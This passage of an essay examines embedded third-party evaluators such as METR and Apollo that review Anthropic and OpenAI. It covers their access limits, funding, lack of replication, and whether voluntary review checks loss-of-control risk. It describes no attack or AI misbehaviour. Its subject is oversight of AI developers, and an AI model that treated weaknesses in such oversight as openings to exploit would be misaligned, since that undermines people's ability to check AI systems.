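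OpenAI has put more conditions on what reviewers can report. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months there, but it can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company a say over what a worried employee can contribute. Apollo can at least reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

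METR is financially more independent than many boards. The Army pays for its own reviews, while METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for this work. It does accept free access to models, which it also uses for other research. METR's *Updates* mention about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it could survive losing any one company's favor, though access to that company's models would be harder to replace. Under a different arrangement, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses use AI, so it stands to lose customers if its evaluations alarm them.

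Hardly anyone repeats these reviews. Los Alamos and Livermore can each model the same warhead, but no second group has analyzed the data behind METR's estimate that progress had doubled. A second analysis could well give a different result, since METR's main calculation from benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic and OpenAI now have several reviewers each, but OpenAI has given each of its four a different focus, so they examine more topics but don't check each other's results. A company could ask two groups to estimate the same number from the same files, without letting them confer until both had finished.

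Anthropic can ignore METR, much as the Army can ignore its panels. But a government owns its weapons laboratories and can change their rules, as Congress did when it made red teams compulsory, while AI reviewers have only the access a company agrees to give. A regulator with the Commission's powers could demand the missing files but would still need people who understood them.

### Is voluntary review enough?

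*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors act for a government, and suspects that a weak check could be worse than none if it persuades people that someone is overseeing the company.

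Most of this description is accurate. METR's authority can be revoked, and its own disclosures support the point about social ties. But the conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check is too strong. METR got Anthropic to correct a claim about how it had trained its models, rejected the company's evidence on automated research, and publicly doubted the company's position on a warning threshold. Reviewers with no such ties might have been harsher, but nobody had offered them Anthropic's files.

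Amodei defends voluntary measures as part of a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that a precaution is practical and its rivals come under pressure to copy it. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who had criticized Anthropic for dropping its promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei argued that the company needed flexibility. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research center on AI governance, partly agrees, arguing that honest limits are better than promises a company won't keep. It describes risk reports as valuable for their openness but still largely dependent on what the company says about itself.

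OpenAI's behavior is some evidence for the race to the top. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, and two months later the company had signed agreements with four organizations. But Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI granted far less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Companies may well match each other's announcements more closely than each other's practices. A legal minimum for access would prevent this, and companies that already meet it would have little reason to object.

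Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the reviews may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Access and resources have clearly improved since 2025. Influence is much harder to judge. METR agreed with Anthropic in October 2025 and in May, October and November 2026 that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. Anthropic could publish what it would do now, while it has no particular model to defend.
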